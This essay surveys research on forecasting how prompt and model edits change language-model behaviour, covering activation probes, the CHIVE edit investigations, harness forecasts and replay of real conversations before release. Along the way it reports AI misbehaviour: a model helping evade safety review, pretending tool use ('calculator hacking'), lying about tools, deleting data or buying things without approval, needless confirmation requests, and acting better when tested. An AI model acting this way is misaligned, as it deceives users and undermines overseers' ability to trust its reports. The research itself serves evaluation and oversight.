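Success with steering may not carry over to prompts. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under realistic assumptions, almost no steered state exactly matches a state that some prompt could produce, because the possible prompts are too few to fill the space of activations. A prompt could still produce similar behavior without an exact match, but when they searched for matching prompts on three open models, they found none that came close. Forecasting the effects of prompt edits with the map and probes would therefore require replacing v with the change in activations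 that an edit causes, and testing the forecasts again.

### What a team needs to use these methods

The first requirement is access to the model's activations. The shop that runs a support assistant probably rents its model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and sees only text, so the company could use these methods but the shop couldn't. The shop might be able to use activations from a stand-in model instead. He and Jiralerspong predicted Qwen3.5's answer activations from those of the older Qwen2.5. Their predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation, compared with 86 percent when they used Qwen3.5's own activations. But they needed answer activations from Qwen3.5 to train the predictor. Lee and colleagues reported promising early results when they applied rankings from one small Gemma model to another, though those two models are much more alike than a small open model and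 a frontier one.

A team also has to name the behavior in advance. Most companies already check for toxicity and sycophancy, so a toxicity direction might have given some warning about Grok's retired instructions if someone had tried it on hostile threads. But nobody would have had a direction ready for a model that invents a file name because of a rule about "NO other text".

With a sparse autoencoder, a team could instead look at which features change between the old and new prompts, without choosing a behavior first. But it is hard to tell which of those features affect the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give the example of Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd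 raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. Across four models, forecasts based on how sensitive the output was to each feature got the direction of the change right in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for forecasts based on association alone. The association forecasts probably did worse in part because they were based only on the last token and missed features active elsewhere.

Finally, the team has to validate each direction on the model it uses. Steering reliably changed only 47 to 52 of the 67 behaviors that Ong and colleagues targeted. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the persona-vector procedure to 240 traits and kept only those for which enough pairs of contrasting prompts produced clearly different scores.

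Even a validated direction can stop working when the context changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. They made sure it still worked when a prompt told the model to answer everything with the opposite. They then had the model process a conversation about whether it was conscious. For questions on that topic, the direction flipped, marking answers as true that it had marked as false, while basic science questions were mostly unaffected. A conversation scripted by another model had the same effect. A long system prompt or a fetched document might do something similar, although a story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. A team would therefore need to revalidate its directions by sampling responses to the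 new prompt, and those samples would already show much of what it wanted to forecast.

Most of these experiments predicted traits, code structures or the effects of steering. When Karvonen and colleagues tested forecasts of the effects of actual prompt edits, tools for reading activations gave no benefit over reading the transcript.

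## Training and testing predictors of prompt edits

A separate model can forecast an edit's effect by reading the prompt, the response and the proposed change. To test such a predictor, researchers need many edits with measured effects. Random edits are a poor source because most do nothing and many of the rest have obvious effects. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that looks for surprising behaviors and the edits that change them. They used its results to train and test predictors.

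### How CHIVE finds informative edits

CHIVE first samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. For each behavior, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can answer from a single response, and this question stays fixed. The investigator then tries 5 to 15 edited prompts, sampling 30 new responses to each and comparing the rate of the behavior with the original rate. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and CHIVE discards investigations with low scores.

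Gemma's misreading of a short script, where renaming two inputs cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, came from one of these investigations. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function could return anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. The investigator also tried other edits:

| Edit | Responses with the error | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% | Effective |
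| Rename only "max" | 17% | Effective |
| Rename only "min" | 7% | Effective |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% | Effective |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Left out |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what each input does | 73% | Ineffective |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | Ineffective |

Renaming either input removed most of the error, so most of it came from the combination of the two names. The comment barely helped, although many programmers would have expected it to solve the problem.

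Another investigation began with a model that helped an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight. The investigator traced this to a system-prompt line that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". A company might well add this line to make its assistant less evasive. Like the style advice among Grok's retired instructions, it looks harmless unless one considers the request that will accompany it.

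### What the labels leave out

An edit counts as effective if it moved the behavior rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it moved the rate by at most 15. The test excludes edits in between. The predictor has to predict whether each edit would move the rate by at least 30 points.

The gap reduces labeling errors from sampling noise. If an edit truly lowers a rate from 65 to 35 percent, samples of 30 responses from before and 30 from after could easily show a drop of 6 to 54 points. But the edits in the middle are the hardest to predict, so leaving them out raises the predictors' scores. A company can't leave them out, because it has to run the edits to find out which ones they are.

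The minimum rate of 30 percent also excludes rare behaviors. The shop's support assistant refused 8 percent of requests, so its refusals would not have been included. Even an edit that eliminated a behavior found in 40 percent of responses would fall short of the 50-point change needed to count as effective.

The main results also exclude effects with no apparent cause. In one example, small changes to a prompt changed the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues kept an edit only if the explanation named a concrete mechanism, the result recurred when another agent made the edit from a description, and the edit changed just one thing. For Gemma, these filters and balancing the two labels reduced 4,433 edits to 1,294.

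This makes the test easier than real prompt editing, where many effects are unstable. Restoring all 4,433 edits lowered the scores by only a few points, so the filters don't explain most of the predictors' success. But the larger set still leaves out edits that fall between effective and ineffective, so it doesn't show how much lower the scores would be with those included.

### What a reader can predict from the transcript

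Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an observer can predict a model's behavior after a change to its input. Researchers often use it to judge an explanation by testing whether the observer predicts better after seeing it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with both people and language models as observers. Hase and Potts turned the idea into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts how the first model would answer a changed question, such as one with a hint removed.

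Karvonen and colleagues first tested predictors without any explanation. They gave each predictor the transcript, a description of the behavior, its current rate and the proposed edit. Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 on the edits for Gemma, so it ranked a random effective edit above a random ineffective one about four times in five. GPT-5.5 scored 0.819 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.793. When Opus's probabilities were converted to yes-or-no answers, it correctly classified 73 percent of the effective edits and 74 percent of the ineffective ones.

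These figures come from a test in which about half the edits were effective. Suppose that only 50 of a team's 1,000 candidate edits would change a behavior this much. At the same accuracy, Opus would flag about 37 of those 50, along with 247 of the other 950. A flagged edit would have a 13 percent chance of being effective, compared with 5 percent for one picked at random. The flags would help the team decide what to test first, but they wouldn't show that an edit is effective. There might be fewer false alarms in practice, because the investigator had thought every edit in the test worth trying, while many of the team's edits would be obviously harmless.

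The predictor also received information that a developer often lacks: which behavior to consider, an example of it and how often it occurred. When a team adds a line to a system prompt, the behavior that matters may not have appeared yet.

Seeing the model's reasoning may make forecasting easier. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning turned on and included in the transcript, the AUROC was 0.87. But reasoning can point to the wrong cause. A user gave the model a list of 14 television shows and asked for a story about two of them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning included a remark that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from first place on the list to last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

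### Why activation tools added nothing

Karvonen and colleagues then gave the predictors three tools for reading the target model's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in words. The third was a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature. A predictor could use its tool up to five times per edit. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of predictor and tool on the Gemma edits.

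| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning. Allowing more calls or showing more tokens per call made no difference. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, without any gain.

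The main reason seems to be that the tools' output mostly repeated what was already in the transcript. It usually mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated this link for only 3 of 479 effective edits. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of effective edits and 30 percent of ineffective ones, but adding them to the transcript-based forecasts raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

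The tools shifted the predictors' answers, mostly toward "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on effective edits and rose from 74 to 81 percent on ineffective ones, so the gains and losses roughly canceled.

In one case, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the description of a different tool, where it was a default value. Given only the transcript, the predictor identified this source and estimated a 56 percent chance that changing the default would change the behavior. The natural-language autoencoder described the activations as being about famous streamers, and xqc is one. With this description added, the predictor lowered its estimate to 32 percent, which was wrong because the behavior did change. An edit to one tool's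 description can therefore change how a model uses another tool.

The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. In those tests, a concept that was active inside the model but absent from the prompt was a strong clue. The cause in CHIVE's cases is usually already in the prompt and is hard to pick out from everything else there.

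Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. They described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every behavior, both models named the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. This suggests that a capable reader can often come up with the same explanations without the tool, although defenders of these tools often say that their strength is suggesting explanations rather than choosing between them. Four cases are too few to settle the matter.

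Weaker baselines partly explain why other forecasts from activations succeeded. Lee and colleagues compared their feature counts with ten sampled outputs, and Ong and colleagues compared their forecasts with simple similarity scores and earlier measurements. Neither comparison included a frontier model reading the text. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measures how many of a model's layers change noticeably when it receives a system prompt, and reports a strong correlation (0.76) between this depth and the size of the effect on behavior. However, a model that read the prompts might also have predicted which ones would have large effects, and the depth doesn't identify which behavior will change.

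The other difference is that CHIVE's tools read activations only from the original transcript. Persona vectors and feature counts use activations from the new prompt, which contain information about the edit that CHIVE's predictors lacked. The rule against altering the prompt kept CHIVE's predictors from processing the edited version, even without sampling an answer, so the result doesn't show whether processing it would have helped.

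In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) calculated a model's next-word probabilities for the same response with and without a prompt edit. They then trained a small network to change the activations under one prompt so that the probabilities matched those under the other. In their main test, the edit added a user's suggestion that the author of a moral dilemma was in the wrong, which lowered a small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3 to 62.5 percent. Much of the edit's influence passed through the wording of the question and tokens such as line breaks and punctuation.

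An agent choosing which tokens to inspect could easily overlook these. But that probably doesn't explain the CHIVE result, because giving the predictor a description of every token in short transcripts didn't help either. Im and colleagues' method can't replace running the model on the edited prompt, since it needs the model's output under both prompts. It is better suited to explaining an effect already found.

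### Training predictors on measured edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train two models to predict their own behavior. Each training example paired one of the model's own transcripts with a question about whether a particular edit would change the behavior, and the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples that Opus produced. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B trained on about 40,000 examples that it produced by investigating itself, so it could not have been only copying a stronger model.

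Both models improved on new investigations from the same source of prompts and on a different source, in which an automated auditor leads a model through simulated scenarios over many turns. On every set, their AUROC was within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. On the unfiltered edits, the small model outperformed Opus by 0.015 and the large one by 0.033. The advantage was greatest for behaviors with vague causes, so training may teach a model about tendencies that are hard to see in a single transcript.

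The training also carried over to planted hints, which the examples did not target. In one test, a user described a dispute and gave an opinion about who was at fault, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without the opinion. The table shows how often each model answered "yes".

| Model | When the opinion had changed the verdict | When it had made little difference |
|---|---|---|
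| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% |

The small model went from useless to better than Opus. The large model still missed 89 percent of the cases where the opinion mattered. Its AUROC improved substantially, so it had learned to give those cases higher probabilities, but these rarely exceeded one half. A team using such a predictor would need to choose its own cutoff by checking the forecasts against edits whose effects it had already measured.

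Success with planted hints can be misleading, because the hint is the obvious explanation for the model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues report that Hase and Potts's method gained 35 points on hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. CHIVE's training transferred better, possibly because its examples cover thousands of different behaviors.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models have privileged access to their own behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples of one model's behavior, then repeated the experiment with the other model's behavior. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Li, Guo and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025).

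Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned its general habits, which takes more data when the behaviors are so varied. The question format may also matter, since Li and colleagues asked for a single letter, while CHIVE's questions concern a rate over many long responses.

Training models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. The explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong models, though they helped weak ones predict the effects of edits. For now, training models to make yes-or-no forecasts about particular edits is more reliable.

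### Predictors for agents and safety tests

CHIVE tested effects on single responses of at most 500 tokens. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts about a coding agent. GPT-5.4 repeatedly edited the agent's harness, including its system prompt, tools and memory. For each round of edits, it listed which of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks the edits should fix and which they might break. The next round of tests showed whether these predictions were right.

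| Forecast | Share of named tasks that changed as predicted | Share of actual changes it named |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 51.4% |
| Fixes, random guessing | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Regressions, random guessing | 5.6% | 5.4% |

GPT-5.4 was much better than chance at predicting fixes but missed about eight of every nine regressions. Random variation can't easily explain the whole gap, because it affects fixes too, though some of the regressions were probably random failures that no forecaster could have predicted. GPT-5.4 designed each edit to solve particular failures it had analyzed, so it had good reason to predict those fixes. Predicting a regression required identifying side effects on tasks the edit wasn't meant to change. Developers have the same difficulty, and a company that relied on such forecasts would hear mostly about the benefits of its edits.

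Lin and colleagues also found that the effects of individual changes weren't additive. When tested separately, the new memory, tools and "middleware" (code that steps in while the agent runs) produced gains in the success rate that sum to 11.1 points, but the complete new harness raised it by only 7.3 points.

Forecasts can improve an edit before anyone tests it. In *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026), one model proposes a change to an agent's code and a forecaster predicts the result on each task. If the predicted total is lower than the current agent's score, the first model receives the forecast and can revise its change once. The system then tests the new agent regardless of the forecast. Every five rounds, a model uses the forecaster's past errors to rewrite its code and instructions, and the new version replaces the old one only if it predicts the next five results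 better.

On 166 held-out coding tasks, agents from this system had a solve rate 13.25 percentage points higher than the starting agent's, compared with a gain of 5.42 points for the same process without forecasts. The forecasts used tokens, but a smaller advantage remained when both processes had the same total budget. Asking for a revision of every change without a forecast helped less than asking for one with a forecast, so the benefit didn't come only from revising.

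The evidence that the forecaster learns from experience is weaker. Rewritten versions of the forecaster beat the current version in 19 of 28 comparisons on new edits, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. In selected runs, the final forecasters had 9 to 24 percent less error than the initial ones on a fixed set of early edits, but some of the final forecasters may have learned from those edits.

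In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) combined forecasting with a small measurement. They ran Gemma-3-4B with 100 system prompts and measured how often it failed to refuse in a safety test. The failure rate ranged from 22 to 80 percent across the prompts. A full test took 2,622 requests, but their predictor needs only a few responses from a new configuration. It finds fully tested configurations that gave similar responses and combines their failure rates with the new configuration's own results.

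Helm and colleagues scored how well this method identified the quarter of configurations with the highest failure rates, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect predictor scores 1. It scored 0.62 with five requests and 0.86 with 50. In a related experiment on 79 models, using the earlier results reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points with five requests, but by only 0.3 points with 50. Past results are most useful when a team can run only a few requests. The method still requires running the new configuration, so it is closer to an efficient test than to a pure forecast.

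### Forecasting an edit or running it

Karvonen and colleagues accept the objection that anyone who can sample from the model can run the edit instead of predicting its effect, and they write that a good score on their test is "not useful in itself". The objection is right for a single edit and a short answer. Their full investigations cost one to two dollars each, not counting the cost of running the model under study, while checking one edit costs much less.

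Few teams would accept a forecast that is wrong a quarter of the time to save 65 cents, which is roughly what they would save by forecasting the effect of a prompt edit instead of sampling 30 responses. Karvonen and colleagues used Opus prices of 5 dollars per million tokens read and 25 per million written. At those prices, 30 responses cost about 68 cents if the prompt has 2,000 tokens and each response has 500. A forecast from the same model might cost 2 or 3 cents.

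The savings matter more when there are many edits to rank. Running all 1,000 candidates would cost about $675. Forecasting them all and running only the 284 or so that Opus flagged in the earlier example would cost about $220, but the team would miss 13 of the 50 edits that have a large effect. Those misses are acceptable in a search for a better prompt, where any good candidate will do, but not in a check for harmful side effects, where a single miss can cause an incident.

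A predictor used to search for better prompts can also be much simpler than a frontier model. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) trains ten small neural networks on prompts that already have scores. Each network predicts a new prompt's score from a numerical summary of its text, and disagreement between the networks shows how uncertain the prediction is. Comparing many small variations of a prompt this way takes little compute.

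Training a predictor on CHIVE data is harder to justify on cost alone. The Opus calls used to produce Qwen3-8B's training examples cost about $26,000. Even if the trained model's forecasts were free, it would have to replace about a million Opus forecasts, at 2.5 cents each, to recover that cost.

Forecasts would save the most money on long agent runs, but the evidence for them is weakest there. At Bhardwaj's estimate of 5 to 15 dollars per run, thirty runs of one edited configuration would cost 150 to 450 dollars. CHIVE's accuracy was measured on short answers, and the forecasts in Lin and colleagues' agent experiment missed most regressions.

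Some edits can't be run. One of the CHIVE researchers gives examples in a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. A model might avoid serious harm only because it recognizes a test. To check this, researchers would need a scenario that the model takes for real, which is very hard to build if the harm is, for instance, killing someone. A model's answers might also have flaws too subtle for people to notice, so nobody could count how often they occur. The researcher thinks reading activations is most likely to be useful in such cases, which CHIVE doesn't test.

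But nobody can score a forecast without a measured outcome, so its accuracy in these cases is unknown. CHIVE instead uses questions that resemble the hard ones but have answers that researchers can check. The behaviors it covers are simpler than many that concern safety researchers, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. The activation tools might do better on the more complex behaviors, but their failure on simpler ones is a bad sign. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims that rest on these tools as suggestive evidence only, including claims in Anthropic's safety reports. They would prefer to verify such claims by changing the prompt or the activations and measuring the result, though they note that designing a change that isolates the suspected cause is often difficult.

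## Replaying real conversations before release

Before releasing a change, a company can take users' past conversations with its product, generate the next response with the new system and count how often a behavior appears. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on ChatGPT in 2026 and called it deployment simulation.

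The company runs a copy of the new system on last month's conversations and measures what it does. It then forecasts that the real product will behave the same way in next month's conversations.

### How a replay works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to that message. The part they keep is called the prefix.
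2. The candidate model writes the next response to each prefix, in a setup meant to match the product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A judge model with fixed instructions labels every response for each kind of misbehavior. The share it flags is the estimated rate.
5. After release, the same judge labels real responses, and the researchers compare the two rates.

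Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 covered harmful content, such as harassment or extremism, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use because the sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

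Most forecasting methods require someone to name the behavior in advance, and the audit in the third step could help with this problem. When GPT-5.1 came out, it had a new behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which it used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have exposed the behavior before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, on a fairly common behavior that OpenAI already knew about.

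### Replaying a changed prompt

Williams and colleagues tested only model changes, so their results are indirect evidence about prompt edits. But the method doesn't require a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents it as a general technique that could simulate any property of a deployed model.

Suppose the shop wants to test a new line in its support assistant's system prompt. It could take 5,000 recent customer messages, each with the conversation leading up to it, and generate one response with the old prompt and one with the new, keeping the model, tools and settings the same. It could then compare the refusal rates. It can also compare the old prompt's replayed responses with the ones customers received. Because the model and prompt are the same in both, any consistent difference must come from the test setup. Unlike a regression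 suite, the sample reflects the mix of requests customers make, including kinds that nobody thought to test.

A few hundred conversations per version are enough to detect a rise in refusals from 8 to 14 percent. Rare behaviors take far more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 cases per 100,000 responses, with separate conversations for each version, the shop would need

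n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00010 + 0.00015) / 0.00005² ≈ 780,000

conversations per version. With 200,000 per version, it could reliably detect only a rise to a little more than double the old rate. At the prices and lengths in the CHIVE example, generating those 400,000 responses would cost about $9,000, not counting the judge.

For its later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But each model ran with its own system prompt, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the prompt. Running both models with both prompts would separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

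The same system card reports a test that changed only the instructions, though it used constructed tasks instead of real conversations. The models worked in realistic office software, with or without a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. With the policy, the share of runs with a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, fell from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for Sol but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for Astra. Someone forecasting the policy's effect on Astra from Sol's result would have expected the rate to fall by more than half, but it fell by about an eighth.

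CHIVE edits prompts from real conversations, which is also close to a prompt-only replay, but its investigator wrote a different edit for each case. A company needs to know what one edit does across all its conversations, and whether the estimate is still accurate after release.

When a team replays conversations to test a prompt edit, the earlier replies in each prefix still come from the old prompt. If the new prompt asks for a warmer tone, the model will see its own cooler replies and may partly continue in that style. Effects that build up over a conversation, as Grok's probably did when its replies became part of the thread, could therefore look smaller in a replay than in use. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but those experiments also changed the model. A team could check for the problem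 by separately examining conversations with only one user message, which contain no earlier replies.

### Predicting the direction of a change

Williams and colleagues could compare replay with OpenAI's usual safety test for nine categories. The usual test uses difficult prompts from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The comparison covered three model changes, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of these, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

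Part of this gap comes from one category, extremism. No model gave an unsafe response to the difficult prompts about extremism, so that test couldn't predict a direction, and Williams and colleagues counted it as wrong all three times. Without extremism, replay scores 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 of 10, which still favors replay but is a small difference in a small sample. However, the difficult prompts couldn't detect a large increase in extremist content that replay did detect, and that is a real weakness.

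In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, replay predicted the direction correctly 8 times and the difficult prompts did so 9 times, compared with about 7 for guessing. Many prompt edits probably have effects of this size on most behaviors, so a slight rise or fall in replay is weak evidence of which way the real rate will move.

The estimated rates also correlated with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and model. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. But a high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast.

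### Replay against a forecast of no change

Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that replay would be more accurate for GPT-5.4 than assuming the same rates as before, but the results did not support it.

They describe the size of an error with the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of two rates divided by the smaller:

error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

A forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 has an error of 2 whether the real rate is 10 or 40, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. The table shows rates per 100,000 responses for six of the 20 categories.

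| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Error of replay | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
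| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Replay did best in the first row, where lying about tools became three times as common with the new model and replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. In the last three rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than replay. Across all 20 categories, the median error was about 1.5 both for replay and for assuming no change.

The registered test used a different score, the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed counts are if the forecast is right. For K flagged responses out of N and a forecast rate p, the score per response is

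−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. Replay had the better score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average, and the test gave a p-value of 0.66, far from significant. Common behaviors weigh heavily in this score. The miss on fabricated facts alone canceled the gain from lying about tools, and calculator hacking then tipped the average against replay.

Replay's advantage over the forecast of no change was not significant in any version of the analysis. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, before the release. In April they improved the replay software and registered new forecasts, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. Later they found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the forecast of no change look worse than it was. In the corrected version, replay beat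 rates estimated from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but they don't treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

They point out that replay did better on large changes, which matter most. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is a fair defense, since a forecast of no change can never warn anyone. But a company can't know before release which group a behavior belongs to. It therefore makes sense to use replay as an alarm. If it shows a large change, the team should read the flagged responses and investigate, but shouldn't treat the estimated rate as exact.

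### The largest miss

The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, so the symmetric multiplicative error was 35.2 / 1.7, or about 21. The forecast also implied that the behavior would become much rarer than it was with GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common. Bad luck in sampling can't explain the error, because in 200,000 responses a rate of 1.7 amounts to three or four cases, while a rate of 35.2 would produce about 70.

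A forecast can have a large multiplicative error and still miss few cases. The forecast for calculator hacking missed about 34 cases per 100,000 responses. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5 but missed 195 per 100,000. Which error is worse depends on how much harm each case does.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own conversations. They could then make two comparisons:

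- The replayed rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations against its real rate. The model and the source of the conversations are the same, so a difference comes from the test environment.
- The replayed rate on GPT-5.2's conversations against the replayed rate on GPT-5.4's. The model and the environment are the same, so a difference comes from changes in what users write.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating responses with different software from the product's, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are another likely cause, because a replay can't easily reproduce the web as it was when the user asked.

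This fault matters for forecasting because it was an accidental configuration change. The replay used the same model as the product but different surrounding software, and the rate of at least one behavior seems to have shifted by a factor of more than ten. Nobody predicted the shift, much as OpenAI was surprised by the effect of the harness on its ARC-AGI-3 scores. A team that replays a prompt edit should therefore use the product's own software wherever possible, including the same tools, settings and conversation handling.

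Replaying the old version as well removes some of the remaining error. GPT-5.2's real rate of harassment was 56.0 per 100,000, but its replayed rate was 37.6. GPT-5.4's replayed rate was 36.5, which suggests a fall of about a third when compared with GPT-5.2's real rate, but almost no change when compared with its replayed rate. The second estimate is much closer to the truth, since the real rate rose by about an eighth. OpenAI used this kind of control in April 2026 for its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), replaying both the old and the new model on the same conversations.

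The control works only if the environment distorts both versions in the same way. In the GPT-5.5 replay, fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, which might affect the two models differently. The company called its pipeline "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. The control also fails if a behavior rarely appears in the replay. If a missing tool prevents calculator hacking, the rate will be close to zero with both prompts, even if the edit changes it a lot in the real product.

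### Changes while the model stayed the same

Williams and colleagues also tracked the weekly rate of each behavior while a single model was in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. In the quarter of categories with the most variation, changing the model made the bigger difference.

Some of the weekly variation probably came from users, who ask different things during school terms and holidays. But OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these periods, and the analysis can't separate the effects of these changes from shifts in what users asked. The data may therefore contain the unmeasured effects of several real prompt edits.

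This makes a before-and-after comparison of a live product unreliable. Suppose the shop adds its new line on Monday and refusals are higher that week than the week before. The new line may be responsible, or customers may have sent in more returns after a holiday. Replaying both prompts on the same conversations avoids this problem, and so does giving the two prompts to random groups of users at the same time. To learn from past edits, a company needs to store the prompt version with every conversation. It could then replay conversations from before an edit with both prompts and compare the predicted effect with what happened after it.

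The weekly variation also affects which conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues sampled from the previous model's whole period of use, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. A small wording change is unlikely to alter what users ask, so this source of error may matter less for prompt edits than for new models. But with a new tool, users will make requests they never made before, and old conversations can't show how the model will handle them.

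### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users, a problem called evaluation awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Replay should reduce this problem because the messages come from real users.

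Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare GPT-5.2's real conversations, its replayed conversations and six groups of standard evaluations. For the first measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. For the other two, a monitor read the model's reasoning.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Standard evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
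| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
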